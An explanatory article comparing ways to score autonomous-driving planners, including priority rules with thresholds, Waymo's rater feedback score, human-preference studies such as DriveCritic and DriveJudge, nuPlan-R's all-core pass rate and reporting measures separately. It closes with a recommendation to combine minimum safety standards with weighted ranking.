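A strict priority rule that puts headway first would rank A above B even if B's headway score were 0.999. Whether A is the better planner depends on what the score measures. B's 0.9 could mean that it kept a time gap of 1.8 seconds instead of the target of 2. At 20 m/s, that is only 4 m closer, and B's smoother, faster trip seems worth it. But if B kept a 2-second gap for 90% of the time and a 0.3-second gap for the rest, A is better despite its rougher ride.

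The usual repair is a threshold. Censi and colleagues' rule for passing an obstacle counts only the shortfall below a chosen clearance, C₀:

violation = max(0, C₀ − distance).

A headway rule could similarly measure violations as max(0, 1.8 − time gap). Planners that keep 1.8 and 2 seconds would then both have a violation of zero, so the lower-priority rules would decide, and B wins on both. Without a threshold, the lower-priority rules would rarely matter, because two planners almost never have exactly the same headway.

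The result depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the threshold. If B kept a headway of 1.79 seconds, it would lose to A again. Treating small differences as ties instead can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three planners score 1.00, 0.96 and 0.92 for headway and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for comfort, and headway scores within 0.05 of each other count as tied. The 0.96 planner beats the 1.00 planner on comfort, the 0.92 planner beats the 0.96 planner on comfort, and the 1.00 planner beats the 0.92 planner on headway. A fixed threshold avoids this because it holds every planner to the same limit.

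Strict priority is also sensitive to chance when the top rule concerns rare events. If one planner crashes in one of 100 scenes and another never crashes, a top rule against collisions ranks the second planner first, although a single crash could be bad luck. Averaging can instead give a crash too little weight, because the crash lowers the score of only one scene. If the first planner scores zero in the scene where it crashes and 0.95 in the other 99, its average is 0.94, which beats a planner that never crashes and scores 0.93 throughout.

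### How Waymo's rater feedback score works

Human judgement can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. One shows a flock of birds, for which TTC is hard to calculate. Emergencies can also justify driving partly off the road, which PDMS heavily penalizes.

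For each rated scene, a model generates up to 64 five-second trajectories, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. A trained rater picks three, including at least one good one, and scores each out of 10. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving, and may deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

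The rater feedback score then compares a planner's trajectory with these three references:

1. It measures how far the plan is from each reference after 3 and 5 seconds, both along the direction of travel and sideways.
2. At 3 seconds, the plan gets the reference's full rating if it is within 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways. At 5 seconds, the limits are 7.2 m and 1.8 m. These limits apply when the reference starts at 11 m/s or more, and shrink to half that size at low speed.
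3. Outside the limits, the rating is multiplied by 0.1^(r − 1), where r is the larger of the two distances as a multiple of its limit.
4. The plan takes the highest result from the three references at each time. The score is the average for the two times, with a minimum of 4.

Suppose a plan is 5 m ahead of a reference at both 3 and 5 seconds, with no sideways error. The reference is rated 10, and the other two references give lower results. At 3 seconds, r is 5/4 = 1.25, so the plan gets 10 × 0.1^0.25 ≈ 5.6. At 5 seconds, it is within the limit and gets 10. Its score is the average of the two, 7.8.

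*NTR* (2026) describes the last step differently, saying that the plan takes its rating from the closest reference. The difference matters when a good and a bad reference are close together, because under Waymo's rule a plan that exactly matches the bad one can still get the good one's rating.

### What raters can see

Raters see camera images, a map and the recorded movements of other road users, with the candidate trajectories drawn in. They can step through the scene and see how close each trajectory comes to the car ahead, so they can judge the distance reasonably well. The time gap is harder to judge because it also depends on speed. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths, so raters cannot see how a driver behind would have reacted to hard braking.

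Raters can spot sudden braking but not most jerk. The wobbling planner in the Bench2Drive example had a very high peak jerk, but its position would differ from that of a smooth drive by less than 2 cm, which is too small to see on a map. Even if raters could see jerk in the references, the score checks a planner's position at only two moments, so a plan could jolt between them without lowering its score.

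The same gap in the calculation can hide a collision. If a reference stops 5 m behind a parked lorry, a plan that ends 7 m further on would hit the lorry but still be within the five-second limit. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) gives three real examples of plans that scored a perfect 10 despite added dangers. One headed towards the edge of the road. Another crept into a junction where the human driver had waited. The reference that raters had given full marks also crept in, so the rating itself is questionable in that case.

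The marking scheme can give quite different plans the same score. A trajectory with one safety fault and no others gets 8 out of 10, the same as one with unnecessary braking and inefficient progress. Both are above 6, the minimum that Xu and colleagues regard as safe and feasible. A plan that turns right when all three references turn left gets 4, the lowest possible score, and so does a safe plan that the raters did not include.

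Developers can also train planners on the ratings. Zhao and colleagues trained their planner by reinforcement learning on the scenes with public ratings, raising its score on those scenes from 7.99 to 8.29, above the human drivers' 8.13. On scenes kept out of training, the score rose only from 7.77 to 7.84.

### Do human judgements change the ranking?

Planners can rank differently on human ratings than on distance error. Among 19 entries to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between the rater feedback score and the average distance from the human driver's path. One entry, WayNet, had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rating than most.

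There are fewer direct comparisons between PDMS and human ratings. AutoVLA has a higher PDMS than NoRD but a lower rater feedback score on Waymo's benchmark (7.56 versus 7.71). This is only weak evidence that the two measures rank planners differently, because developers train separate versions of a planner for each benchmark, and Waymo's scenes are much more unusual than those used for PDMS.

Other researchers have asked people to choose between two trajectories. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,166 test pairs in which EPDMS seemed likely to misjudge the human driver. EPDMS agreed with the annotator's choice in only 41.4% of them, below the 50% expected by chance. In 503 pairs that differed only in progress, EPDMS always favoured the trajectory that went further, but the annotator preferred the slower human driver in 304. One author labelled the whole test set, and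 nobody measured whether other people would agree. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis because it is hard to judge by eye.

The agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs researchers include. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed 304 ambiguous pairs from the same test and found that EPDMS agreed with people in 56.5% of the remaining 862. The annotator had preferred the slower driver in exactly 304 pairs too. EPDMS gets all of those wrong, and removing them would by itself raise its agreement to 56%. The higher figure therefore probably reflects the choice of pairs.

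Sun and colleagues' own method, DriveJudge, keeps EPDMS's rules but uses a model that can interpret images to decide which ones apply. For example, the model can ignore the lane-keeping rule if a car leaves its lane to pass roadworks. The score is a weighted average of the remaining rules. DriveJudge agreed with people in 82.8% of pairs, which is good evidence that context matters. But the collision rule is part of the same average, so high scores on other rules could offset a collision, or the model could wrongly ignore the collision rule.

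Despite these disagreements over individual scenes, DriveJudge and EPDMS ranked eight planners in almost the same order, with only third and fourth place swapped. Most scenes in that test are ordinary, so a few disputed ones have little effect on the average. The two scores also use the same rules, which makes similar rankings likely. A formula can therefore score difficult scenes inaccurately and still rank planners sensibly overall, though a comparison with direct human ratings would be a stronger test.

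### Passing every measure

Requiring a pass on every measure is a simpler way to stop a planner from offsetting a low score on one measure with high scores on others. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced nuPlan's rule-based traffic with vehicles controlled by a learned model and added two results to the usual score. The success rate is the share of scenes with a score above zero. The all-core pass rate is the share in which every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, scores above 0.5. The table shows results on a set of difficult scenes.

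| | Score | Success rate (%) | All-core pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers' recordings | 85.85 | 91.54 | 78.67 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 75.70 | 84.19 | 64.70 |
| PlanTF | 73.41 | 79.41 | 67.28 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.33 | 80.88 | 46.69 |

Diffusion-Planner has a higher score than PlanTF but passes every measure in fewer scenes. PDM-Closed, from Dauner and colleagues, avoids a zero slightly more often than PlanTF, yet its pass rate is 21 points lower. Many of its scenes therefore had a serious weakness that did not reduce the score to zero.

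If a planner must pass every core measure, a minor failure counts as much as a major one. When nuPlan's pass-or-fail comfort measure is among them, a single jolt fails the scene just as a crash does. A pass also doesn't measure how good the driving was beyond the minimum. The more measures an evaluator adds, the fewer scenes pass. A planner that passes each of ten independent measures 97% of the time passes all ten only 74% of the time.

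### Reporting the measures separately

Evaluators can also publish each measure separately, without a total score. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font and colleagues, 2025) defines separate measures of safety, jerk and travel time, which evaluators can examine individually or combine. The safety measure uses an ellipse around each vehicle that gets longer with speed. It records the worst overlap between two ellipses or, if they never overlap, the smallest distance between them.

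Reporting each measure separately keeps information that a total discards. A taxi company and a road-safety regulator can apply their own priorities to the same figures, and both can rule out any planner that is worse than another on every measure without having to weight the measures. But in most comparisons, as with A and B, each planner is better on some measure. Developers can then advertise whichever measure favours them, and buyers still have to choose between the planners.

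The methods differ most in how far a comfortable ride can make up for following too closely:

| Method | A or B? | What comfort can make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | B | 0.25 more comfort offsets 0.1 less headway |
| Headway first | A | Nothing |
| Headway first, with a threshold of 0.9 | B | Nothing below the threshold |
| Every measure above 0.5 | B, because A's comfort is only 0.5 | Nothing at or below 0.5 |
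| Separate measures | No overall winner | The reader decides |

Most benchmarks would probably do best to set minimum standards for safety measures such as headway and use a weighted sum only to rank the planners that meet them. The minimums should be based on braking distances and reaction times, not chosen to produce a convenient ranking. Publishing the separate measures as well would let readers check whether a planner won by a wide margin or because a rival fell just below a minimum. Human raters are most useful for scenes where the rules seem to give the wrong answer, but they cannot replace measurements of jerk.
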